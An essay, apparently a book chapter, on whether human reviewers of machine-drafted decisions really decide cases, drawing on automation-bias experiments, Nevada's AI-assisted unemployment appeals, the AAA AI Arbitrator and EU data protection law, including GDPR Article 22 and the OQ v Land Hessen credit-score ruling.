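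Chen and colleagues also think the public's view of fairness may deserve some weight for its own sake, though not decisive weight. That seems right for institutions that act in everyone's name. If most citizens regard a robot court as unfair even after they understand how it works, a legislature has some reason not to impose one, much as it has some reason to keep trials open to the public even when nobody attends.

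But how fair people rate a decision cannot establish that the complaint is sound. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may believe robot judges are fair when they are not. They imagine courts that hold long hearings with no effect on the result, or that soothe people with false explanations. The German letter about applicable regulations and the judge's brief review come close to this, because both made a decision seem fairer while giving the person judged little or nothing.

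People can also judge a decision to be less fair than it is. Suppose an experiment found that participants rated identical rulings as less fair when a woman had signed them. We would call that prejudice, not evidence that women should not be judges. The participants who marked down the statistical model's forecasts may have made the same kind of mistake. A defender of human judges will reply that the cases differ, because a woman can answer for her ruling and a model cannot. That may well be so, but it is Tasioulas's argument, and its strength does not depend on how participants rated the robot judge.

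Experiments can test the factual claims in such arguments, such as the claim that defendants will find a hearing before a machine pointless, or that nobody will accept a computer's refusal however well it is explained. The evidence so far is against both. The claim that a machine's sentence wrongs the defendant whether or not he minds is not a prediction about how people will respond, so such experiments can't test it.

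## Does a human who reviews the machine's explained result decide the case?

Participants in the fairness experiments seemed to trust a judge who had only glanced at an algorithm's recommendation. Courts and agencies favour a similar compromise, in which a machine recommends a result and explains it, and a human signs. If the human really decides the case, this answers the objection that a machine did, and the person judged also gets an explanation. But a loan officer who always follows the score isn't deciding the case.

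### What makes a decision the reviewer's own

The officer decides the case only if she sees the evidence, has the time and power to depart from the machine's result, and has reasons of her own. She cannot find the letter about the merger that caused the missed payment if she does not have the file, and she will probably miss it if she has only two minutes to read the file. It is hardest to check whether she has reasons of her own, because she can repeat the reasons in the machine's explanation without having weighed them.

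Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, finds a legal version of these conditions in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that a minister may have help finding out what the documents say, but must know the facts and arguments and evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view of them". The minister's assistants were human, so the objection doesn't depend on any weakness of machines.

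Pasquale accepts that the duty has limits. In a later case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages. He would require a minister to read only the core arguments that might decide the matter, not every page.

Recent American laws concentrate on the reviewer's authority and supporting evidence, which employers can document much more easily than they can document that the reviewer thought about the case. Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions requires a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the result, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). Under a new Californian law, employers who rely primarily on a system's output when disciplining or dismissing someone will need a human to corroborate it with supporting information, as Hunton's *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation*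 (2026) explains.

One could test whether a reviewing officer decides the case by reversing the machine's draft. Suppose a bank officer receives a refusal with reasons, finds nothing wrong and signs. If she would also have signed an approval drafted from the same file with equally fluent reasons, the machine decided the case, however carefully she read. The test is unfair in close cases, where a conscientious officer might accept either result. But if the bank slipped some reversed drafts into her pile, withdrew them before they took effect, and found that she had signed nearly all of them, it would be hard to argue that she was deciding anything.

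### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to a machine's output. A reviewer with this bias accepts results she would have rejected if she had worked through the evidence herself. An explanation might help by showing her where the machine went wrong, or hurt by making a bad result look well founded.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) reviews experiments on how explanations affect people's reliance on a machine, and the recent results are mildly encouraging. A 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues gave people partial explanations designed to make the machine's answer easier to check. They deferred to the machine less when it was wrong, and their overall performance improved. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others answers with explanations.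 Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it just as much after its answers got worse.

The explanations a bank is most likely to have are less useful. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2023 in which people saw the machine's output with counterfactuals or a list of how much each factor mattered, and performed little or no better. Related studies found that such explanations didn't help people predict what the system would do with a new case. Buijsman concludes that these methods failed to make the systems understandable, so the results don't show that understanding would be useless. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to work with a list of how much each factor mattered today.

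The answer probably depends on whether checking the explanation takes less effort than deciding the case afresh. If the explanation is that the applicant missed a payment in March, the officer can check the March statement. But if it is that the applicant's overall profile resembles those of people who default, the officer has nothing to look up and can only agree or start again.

Deference can also grow as machines improve. Buijsman describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time on each candidate, clicked on less of the material and did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. Experience helped recruiters who had the weaker system and hurt those who had the better one.

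A more accurate machine can lead to more wrong decisions if its reviewer becomes less alert. Suppose a machine gets 25 cases in 100 wrong and an alert reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, which leaves 10. A better machine gets only 15 wrong, but its less alert reviewer catches 20% of them, which leaves 12.

Reviewers also err by relying on the machine too little. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their minds. The control group got 55.5% right on their own and 53.9% right with the system's help. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, though they would have done far better by copying it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes some of this interference to people's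 need to contribute.

Telling reviewers how accurate the machine is barely changes how often they agree with it. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

Most experiments of this kind use laypeople doing small paid tasks. A trained official with a real claimant might take more care, but a heavy caseload might make her less careful. Dell'Acqua's recruiters are the closest to her position, and their results are the most worrying.

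The hotel-review participants made their own decisions. They saw the evidence, could disagree with the machine, and did. A reviewer can therefore be the one who decides and still make the decision worse. An agency that wants accuracy may need to instruct reviewers quite differently from one that wants a human to decide, and policies on human oversight rarely specify which goal is intended.

### What the policies assume

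In a paper published in 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require humans to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies ask. In his view, the requirement then makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about systems that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the overseer. Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

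Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warned in 2023 that a human and a machine together won't necessarily have the strengths of both, and can have failings that neither has alone. They also distinguished several jobs that lawmakers may want the human to do: correct errors, justify the result, protect the dignity of the person judged, be answerable for the result, or slow the process down. A reviewer meant to slow the process down needs a light caseload, while one meant to be answerable needs real control. A law that requires "a human in the loop" without naming the job gives an agency no guidance on how to equip the reviewer, and makes it hard for anyone else to say that she has failed.

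Clyde (2021) describes a practical dilemma in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. If there are enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own, the machine is unnecessary because they could make the decisions themselves, but with too few reviewers the review is not genuine.

The dilemma does not always hold, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. A referee may need an hour to find the relevant section of a statute but only a minute to confirm that it applies. But Clyde is right about questions of judgement. To check whether a claimant's excuse was reasonable, the referee has to think about the excuse, which is the same work as deciding.

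### What the human is able to change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify these arrangements using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask something outside itself a question, and continue with the answer. Here a human supplies the answers. A question counts as *real* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, not counting the option of halting the program.

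| Arrangement | Real questions to the human | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; she can only stop the process | An officer may block the computer's letter but not alter it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and her answer is the result | An officer sees the score and decides whether to lend |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The system asks why the payment was late, recalculates, asks about the new job, and so on |

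The scheme makes it harder for an organisation to pass off someone who can only stop the machine as a decision-maker, but it is a weaker guide to what people actually do. Chiodo and colleagues themselves point out that, although answering twenty yes-or-no questions along the way is formally equivalent to making one choice at the end from 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, no officer could read a list that long. An officer who always follows the score also counts as taking endpoint action, since her answer could have changed the result, although in practice she does less than a monitor who occasionally stops a letter.

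They favour involved interaction because the human learns something about what the machine is doing from each question, and because the questions divide one large opaque calculation into several smaller ones. But they call one drawback unavoidable. The more often human and machine take turns, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution produced a bad result, and so to assign legal responsibility. An officer who only accepts or rejects the final output has a clear role, but she may have no idea how the machine reached that output.

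A bank may be able to tell whether a loan officer's answer to one of the system's questions changed the result. If it keeps a record of every question and answer, it can change that answer, rerun the system and see whether the loan is still refused. This works less well when an early answer determines the later questions, since nobody knows how the officer would have answered a question she never received. But courts already hold people jointly responsible for decisions they worked out together, without first measuring each person's share.

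Clear attribution, at the other end of the scale, can also be unfair. Chiodo and colleagues describe the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes while an employee sat ready to take over. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, failed to classify her correctly, and warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The employee was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and was held legally to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because the person takes the blame and the system is left undamaged. A benefits officer who signs 80 machine-written refusals a day could end up in the same position.

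### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has set up an arrangement of this kind for unemployment benefit appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the process. Software transcribes the video hearing, and a Google system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. An appeals referee, who is a state employee, verifies the findings. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the system is a language model connected to a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.

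The referee must sign off on the ruling, and officials insist that the tool makes no final decisions. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a human working alone needs between ten minutes and several hours. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35, so the state saves no time on the simplest appeals and the most on those that used to take hours. Half an hour is least likely to be enough for a referee to form her own view of those longer appeals. An expert quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* predicted that the state would save the time it wanted only if the review was "very cursory".

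The referee does have one advantage over the loan officer, because under the existing process she conducts the hearing herself. If the same referee later checks the draft, she will have heard the claimant speak and may notice that the draft leaves something out. But since she no longer writes the draft herself, she loses the chance to discover that she can't produce a convincing reason.

The workflow may discourage her from disagreeing, too. According to a description Pasquale quotes, a referee who disagrees revises the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which takes only a signature. State senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

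The contract required a 90% success rate, measured by the share of rulings that state workers judged correct. Officials tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or overlooked documents. The department's director says these faults have been fixed. Old appeals are a reasonable test because people decided them without the tool. Once referees work from the tool's drafts, their agreement will be poor evidence of its accuracy, because a referee who defers to the tool will also report that it was right.

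Mistakes that the referee misses may be hard to undo. Pasquale cites experts who warned that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. He thinks they were mainly worried about disputed facts and witness credibility, on which courts tend to defer. Courts defer because somebody weighed the evidence. If the referee accepted the machine's assessment of a witness without making their own, the court would be deferring to a judgement that no human had made.

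Pasquale objects that the referee should do the thinking, even if the draft is accurate. Defenders of the plan might compare the software to a law clerk who writes memos for a judge. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, whereas generative AI is "merely a next-token predictor". This is the weaker part of his answer, because it describes how the system produces text but doesn't show that the text lacks good reasons. His better reply comes from *Tickner*, where a summary was not enough even though humans had prepared it. So even if the machine is as good as an excellent clerk, the referee still has to consider the claimant's case herself.

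He would let a computer issue a ticket when a video shows a driver running a red light, or process a fishing licence, as long as there is a person nearby to appeal to. He would reserve human reasoning for cases that are neither simple nor trivial, and unemployment appeals often depend on vague terms and on whose story the referee believes.

Enforcing the duty would be difficult. Pasquale discusses the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but doubted that anyone could define rubber-stamping precisely or verify it easily. The reversed drafts would at least make verification easier, because software can now write a plausible ruling for either side in minutes.

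### An arbitrator with a draft in front of her

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside court, offers a more elaborate version. Its "AI Arbitrator" began with construction disputes between two parties that turn on documents alone, and now also takes commercial cases. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out who does what:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
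2. The system produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
3. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the system's summaries of the key issues, then gives feedback on its analysis of them.
4. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, "Every award remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's." But the same document says the system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. Those tasks are most of what people ordinarily mean by deciding a case, so the arbitrator's claim to the decision has to rest on what she does with the draft.

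In some ways the arbitrator has a better claim to have decided the case than the Nevada referee. She intervenes before the system has reached a result, so she can correct its description of what the dispute is about. The parties also check the summaries, which answers part of Justice Kiefel's worry, because a summary that the losing side has corrected is no longer only someone else's view of its argument. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so the loser could not tell if the arbitrator had adopted the draft word for word.

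In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the New York lawyer Omer Er observes that the arbitrator's task has shifted from deciding afresh to assessing a machine's reasoning. He warns that losing parties may challenge the resulting awards as an improper delegation of the power to decide. A Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. A party would probably struggle to prove such overreliance without an obvious error, such as an invented precedent.

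Consent makes a large difference here. Arbitrators have authority because the parties agreed to arbitrate, and both sides must opt in before the AI system takes part. Two companies could presumably agree to let a machine settle their dispute, but these parties agreed to a process in which the association promises that a human decides. If the arbitrator only signed the machine's decision, the parties could complain that the association broke its promise, whatever they thought of machines deciding cases.

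The promised savings are also smaller than Nevada's. The association claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, while Nevada hoped to cut the time needed to write some rulings from three hours to five minutes. A modest saving is some evidence, though far from proof, that the human still does much of the work.

### Giving the machine a different job

Buijsman thinks the problem is asking a machine for the same thing the human has to decide. If the machine outputs "refuse" and the human has to decide whether to refuse, she can only check its answer, and the experiments suggest that people check badly. Where the stakes are high, he would avoid such uses and give the machine a role that lets the human explain the final decision without mentioning the machine. The machine could then be completely opaque.

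His examples come mostly from medicine. One system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, proposes hypotheses and suggests which further tests would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty, rather than predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor then makes a diagnosis from test results she understands. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each case independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. This arrangement saved effort and found more cancers.

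The example closest to the loan comes from a health insurer. Its system scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee evaluates the rest without any help from the system and pays a sizeable share. So whenever the insurer refuses a claim, a human has considered it, and the claimant can ask that human why.

The bank could copy this. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the formula approves 700. The bank lends to those 700 at once and sends the other 300 files to its officers without the scores. An officer opens the applicant's file, finds the merger letter and grants the loan. If she refuses somebody, she does so for her own reasons. This also largely avoids Clyde's dilemma, because the officers read 300 files instead of 1,000 and read them properly.

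The officer would still know that the machine had not approved any of the files on her desk, and that alone might make her suspicious. The bank could mix in some files that the machine would have approved, so that she could infer less from receiving a file.

A more serious limit is that some approvals can harm other people. An insurer that pays a doubtful claim loses some money. But if a city's software automatically gives a child the last place at a daycare centre, it refuses every other child without a human considering their applications. Automatic release on bail could endanger a victim. Buijsman's design works best where one person's approval takes nothing from anyone else, as with loans, insurance and most benefits.

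The screening example is also hard to transfer to Nevada. In screening, the machine replaced a second radiologist, but an unemployment appeal has only one referee. Having her decide independently of the machine might improve the rulings, but it wouldn't save her any time. The sepsis system is a more useful model. The software could point to the relevant statute, mark where the witnesses disagree in the transcript, and list questions the referee hasn't asked. She would then write the ruling. Such a tool would still influence her, since she may overlook whatever it doesn't mark. Buijsman sees the same risk in medicine, where the design assumes that doctors keep their skill at choosing tests.

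He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, even after counting the errors people make by trusting it too much or too little, then concern for results gives no reason to prefer a less accurate system that can explain itself. The case for the human would have to rest on other values, such as people's control over their own lives. But he thinks the experiments should make us doubt that opaque systems will often lead to better results when the human's role is only to agree or disagree.

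### Who gets the human

All these designs use staff time, which is expensive, so somebody has to decide who receives it. Lévesque argues in *Analog Privilege* that elites receive a disproportionate share. She defines analog privilege as "the unearned ability to bypass AI" and to receive personalised human treatment instead. Being able to stay out of a system is a form of power when the system exists to detect, sort or punish, though exclusion can be a disadvantage when the system is useful, as an automated border gate is for travellers it would let through quickly.

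One of her examples comes from a parent's account of American child welfare services. Predictive software flags poor families for possible mistreatment when they seek mental health care through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Wealthier parents pay a private therapist to treat the same conditions, so their treatment never enters the data and they avoid being flagged for it without anyone granting them an exemption.

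The two cases above fit her pattern. A company with a construction dispute can insist on a traditional arbitrator, because the AI process requires both sides' agreement. But The Nevada Independent reports that Nevada doesn't need the consent of people appealing for unemployment benefits to use its tool on their appeals. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article it published, complains that these people cannot opt out and might not even know about the tool.

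Human attention is not always a privilege. Poor families have long had more attention from caseworkers and police than they wanted, and the gambler who dreads a stranger reading her bank statements would gladly take the computer. Lévesque allows that some uses of AI could narrow social divisions. The insurer's arrangement reverses the pattern she describes, since it reserves employees' time for the people it might refuse. But a business has an obvious incentive to do the opposite. The bank could have an officer telephone its wealthiest customers about a missed payment and send everyone else the computer's letter, while using the same formula and giving the same complete explanation to all of them.

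## Does the law ask for an explanation, a human decision, or both?

In the European Union, a customer who received only the computer's letter could usually demand some of the human attention that the bank gave its wealthier customers without being asked. She could also demand information about how the computer works. These are separate legal claims, and the bank must satisfy each one however much it does for the other. The connection between them has caused trouble, because European data protection law gives the clearest right to information to people whose cases no human decided.

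### Human judgement in the first data protection laws

France restricted decisions by computer in an act of 6 January 1978. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, quotes the act's rule for courts as it stood in 2014. If a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour, the court could not base it on automatic processing meant to assess aspects of that person's personality. The act also prohibited other automated decisions with legal effects, but allowed exceptions.

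The rule for courts, at least in the text Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, has no exception and does not include the word "solely". A judge who bases a sentence on a computed personality score therefore seems to break the rule even if she has considered the score carefully and told the defendant exactly how it works. Italy's data protection code of 2003 was also less strict with private companies, since people had only a qualified right to object to the companies' automated decisions. Both countries' lawmakers seem to have shared the philosophers' sense that a machine's judgement is harder to accept from a court than from a bank.

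The European Commission began drafting rules for all member states in 1990, and *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes its reasons for wanting humans involved. That year, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It argued that they lose their influence if an institution decides solely on the basis of their "data shadow", the profile in its records. In 1992 it added the concern that a computer's results look objective and beyond dispute, so the person using it may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. In a passage that Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, the Commission wrote that a computer could help with a decision, but "human judgment must have its place".

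Both reasons would still apply if an institution published its whole method, because people might still have no influence over the result and officials might still defer to the computer. The Commission dealt with secrecy in a different article of the 1992 draft, which gave people the right to learn the reasoning behind automatic decisions that went against them.

In the Commission's examples, an employer could not reject a jobseeker solely because of her result in a computerised psychological test. A cash machine could refuse a customer who had exceeded his credit limit, because the machine does not profile his personality. A lender could let a computer approve loans, but it had to protect an applicant with a negative score, for example by delaying its answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of her case. The health insurer in Buijsman's example divides its claims in much the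 same way. The Commission also meant to cover the employee who only passes on a result, since its draft prohibited users from strictly applying whatever the system produced.

The European Parliament had suggested allowing these decisions if the person consented. The Commission refused because a jobseeker is in no position to bargain with an employer, so her consent would be a poor safeguard.

### The directive of 1995

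The final directive kept the two claims in separate articles. Article 15 gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected them, and if the processing was meant to evaluate something personal about them, such as their creditworthiness or conduct. Article 12(a) let them learn the logic involved in such a decision.

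Member states had to turn the directive into national law, and Bygrave thought Article 15 let them either ban these decisions or allow companies to make them until somebody objected. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, Austria's act provided that nobody "shall be subjected to" such decisions, while some other countries chose weaker wording. The choice matters because an applicant who does not know that a computer refused her will not think to object.

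One of Bygrave's suggestions comes close to giving independent legal force to the complaint that a machine decided the case. Bygrave argued that, in certain circumstances, the insult to a person's dignity of being judged by a machine might count as a "significant" effect, even without a lost job or loan. The person's feelings would carry legal weight only if a considerable number of other people found them reasonable. If a court accepted this, the experiments on perceived fairness would be relevant evidence, since they can show that many people share the person's reaction.

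On Bygrave's reading, if a person successfully objected, the company had to review the criteria behind the decision critically, but it did not have to change them or consider anything else. A lender could refuse loans automatically if it had suitable safeguards, such as a way for applicants to put their point of view. Zuiderveen Borgesius thought a telephone number on the lender's website might be enough if applicants could call it to ask a human to reconsider. He also found that the article, sometimes called the Kafka provision, had rarely been used by 2014.

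The right to learn the logic may have had more influence on how companies designed their systems. Bygrave pointed out that a company cannot explain a system's logic without understanding it, and concluded that companies had to keep documents showing at least which categories of data a system used and what part they played in its decisions. Grant and colleagues value explanations for much the same reason.

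Companies could withhold some of this to protect trade secrets, though the directive's preamble did not allow them to refuse all information. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that Facebook used the Irish version of this trade-secret exception to restrict what it told people who asked for their data.

### What the GDPR added

In April 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace the directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out the relevant provisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023):

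| Provision | What the person can claim | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(1) | Not to be subject to a solely automated decision | The decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no exception applies |
| Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to express her view, and a way to contest the decision | The company relies on the exception for contracts or for consent |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decision-making and "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The company collects or obtains her data, at least if it makes decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 |
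| Article 15(1)(h) | The same information at her request | At least for decisions of that kind |

Article 22(1) has three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Commission had resisted the consent exception in 1992.

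The CJEU held that Article 22(1) contains a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although its wording still resembles that of the old Article 15 and could suggest that a bank does nothing wrong until the applicant objects. A bank that lets its computer refuse loans is therefore breaking the law unless an exception applies, even if no applicant objects.

Even when an exception allows an automated decision, the person has a right to human intervention. Article 22(3) guarantees this right when the company relies on a contract or on consent. When a national law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that these must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. The GDPR thus often allows a computer to decide first, as long as the person can reach a human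 afterwards.

Recital 71, in the preamble, lists both human intervention and an explanation of the decision among the safeguards a person should have. The articles instead use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, reports much debate among legal and policy experts over how to interpret that phrase. Part of the difficulty is that a company collecting an applicant's data directly has to give her this information when it collects the data. At that point it can describe how its system works, but it cannot explain a decision the system has not yet made.

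### OQ's credit score

The CJEU explained these rules in a case that began with a complaint about reasons. A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

SCHUFA told OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose which factors it considered or how much weight each had, because these were trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to lenders, and that the lenders made the decisions.

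This left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender had refused her but generally would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew but denied having made a decision. Because the right to information about the logic behind a decision applies, at least most clearly, to automated decisions, OQ had to establish that a machine had decided her case before she could learn the reasons.

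The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse turned down her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered that it could. It was the court's first opportunity to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The reasoning had three steps:

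1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the idea is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA produced that probability by automated profiling, so the decision was based solely on automated processing.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

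The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the agency that produced the score could escape the rules on automated decisions by leaving the last step to the bank, and the person judged could not get information about the score from either the agency or the bank.

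In Mr Pintarich's case, the Australian majority held that a letter nobody had thought about was not a decision, whereas the CJEU held that a number produced without human thought could be one. The courts were interpreting different laws, but the European approach is easier on the person judged, who does not have to prove what went on in anyone's mind.

A test based only on how often low scores lead to refusal can also misdescribe a particular case. Suppose that at each of two banks, officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one bank, they sign the refusals without opening the files. At the other, they read every file and conclude that 98 of every 100 applicants are bad risks. A court applying this test would treat the score as decisive at both banks, although at the second a human decided each case. I think this flaw is acceptable, because an applicant can hardly find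 out which kind of officer she had. The ruling also lets the careful officers keep deciding cases, and only makes the agency that supplies the score answerable for it.

In *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021), the law firm HSF Kramer asked whether the decision happens when a score is produced or when someone uses it, and how to regard a human whose discretion an algorithm has already restricted. The CJEU's ruling later settled this for scores that banks follow almost every time. The ruling's implications are less clear for a bank that follows the score in seven cases out of ten.

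The ruling also has the odd consequence that the right to human intervention may not reach anyone who can grant the loan. Article 22(3) provides for intervention by the controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data, which for the score is the credit agency. Where the article applies, OQ could ask a SCHUFA employee to review her score, which might help her if an entry was wrong. But that employee cannot lend her money, and she would have a claim against the bank under Article 22 only if the bank's own refusal was also solely automated.

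The CJEU did not forbid credit scoring, since the exceptions remain available. The Wiesbaden court thought a German law on scoring might provide the necessary authorisation, but doubted that the law was compatible with Article 22. This law requires a scientifically recognised statistical method to show that the data used for a score are relevant to the prediction, and it does not allow scores based only on addresses. These rules require the score to be justified, but they do not require an explanation to the applicant or a human decision. A bank that scored people only by their postcodes would break the rules even if it told every applicant exactly what it was doing.

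### Whether disclosure can replace the human

Suppose the invented bank operates in the EU. It publishes its two-factor formula, sends the applicant her calculation and both counterfactuals, and explains the cut-off of 0.80. Its computer refuses her application without any employee seeing the file. The refusal doesn't fall within an exception to Article 22 as a result, because no exception depends on how much the bank discloses. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision people should be able to avoid.

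The bank could argue that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, but that argument is harder to make when a clerk at another of its branches does the same sum on paper. It could instead ask applicants for explicit consent. Disclosing the formula would help here, because an applicant who has seen it knows better what she is agreeing to. But she would still be entitled to human intervention after a refusal. Under the GDPR, then, even a perfect explanation does not remove the need for a human. At most, it helps the bank meet one of the conditions for automating the first decision.

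These rules suit the gambler who dreads a stranger reading her bank statements, because she can consent to the computer's decision and never ask for human review. They do less for an applicant whose real objection is to the rigid formula. At the branch where the clerk works out the 0.77 on paper, there is no automated processing, so Article 22 seems not to apply, even though the clerk has no more freedom than the computer. The article protects people from a machine's decision in a fairly literal sense, but it does not guarantee them a human with any discretion, and the quality of the human review is a separate problem.

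Suppose instead that a bank gives the applicant a human decision but no explanation. A loan officer reads the applicant's file, considers a score of 0.77 from the bank's system, and makes her own decision. The refusal is then no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses her clearest basis for demanding information about the system's logic. She can still ask for her personal data, but the bank may have to tell her less about the system because a human made the decision.

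The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. For certain decisions, Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", as Douglas quotes it, and of the main elements of the decision. A system can have a role in a decision that a human makes, so this wording also covers the officer who took the 0.77 into account. The applicant claims the explanation from the organisation that uses the system and, unlike OQ, doesn't first have to prove that a machine decided her case. However, the article doesn't give her a right to a human decision-maker, so it separates the complaint about reasons from the complaint about the decision-maker more cleanly than the GDPR does.

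In 2021 a British government taskforce proposed removing Article 22, and with it the right to human review, from UK law. If ministers found that too radical, it wanted them to permit automated decision-making and abolish human review of algorithmic decisions. Elizabeth Denham, the outgoing Information Commissioner, defended the right to human review in her final speech, according to HSF Kramer. Removing the article would also have put the explanation at risk, because the right to information about a system's logic refers to the decisions that Article 22 describes. The government would have had to find another way to define who was entitled to that information.

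Douglas would link the demand for an explanation more closely to the demand for a human decision. He argues that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are too unreliable to help anyone find or overturn an unfair decision. He would therefore allow full automation only with interpretable models, and require their output to include a clear explanation. Under such a law, a bank that could not explain its neural network would have to keep humans in charge.

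Even then, Douglas would not let the bank automate the loan. He thinks nobody should use automated predictions for outcomes that depend on people's choices, such as loan default and reoffending. In his view, predicting how someone will act denies her the chance to act otherwise. This objection is broader than he needs, because a human lender also has to predict whether an applicant will repay. If the prediction wrongs her, it does so whether a person or a machine makes it. Douglas's point about unreliable explanations is stronger, though it counts only against opaque models, not machines in general. He also accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate, which Rudin disputes for structured data such as loan applications. If she is right, lenders would lose very little accuracy by following his rule on interpretable models.

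### Three versions of the right

Laws outside the EU also contain rights to a human decision, but their requirements differ. *The right to human decision*, a survey presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, distinguishes the same three forms as Tasioulas: an appeal to a human, a chance to opt out, and a ban on using machines for some decisions.

The European rules take different forms. The French rule for courts excludes certain automated assessments. The 1995 directive let member states choose between a ban and a right to object. The GDPR starts with a prohibition, but when an exception applies, the person has a right to contest the result before a human. An applicant told she has "a right to a human decision" would have to ask which of these she has, because under some of them she receives the computer's refusal before a human considers her case.

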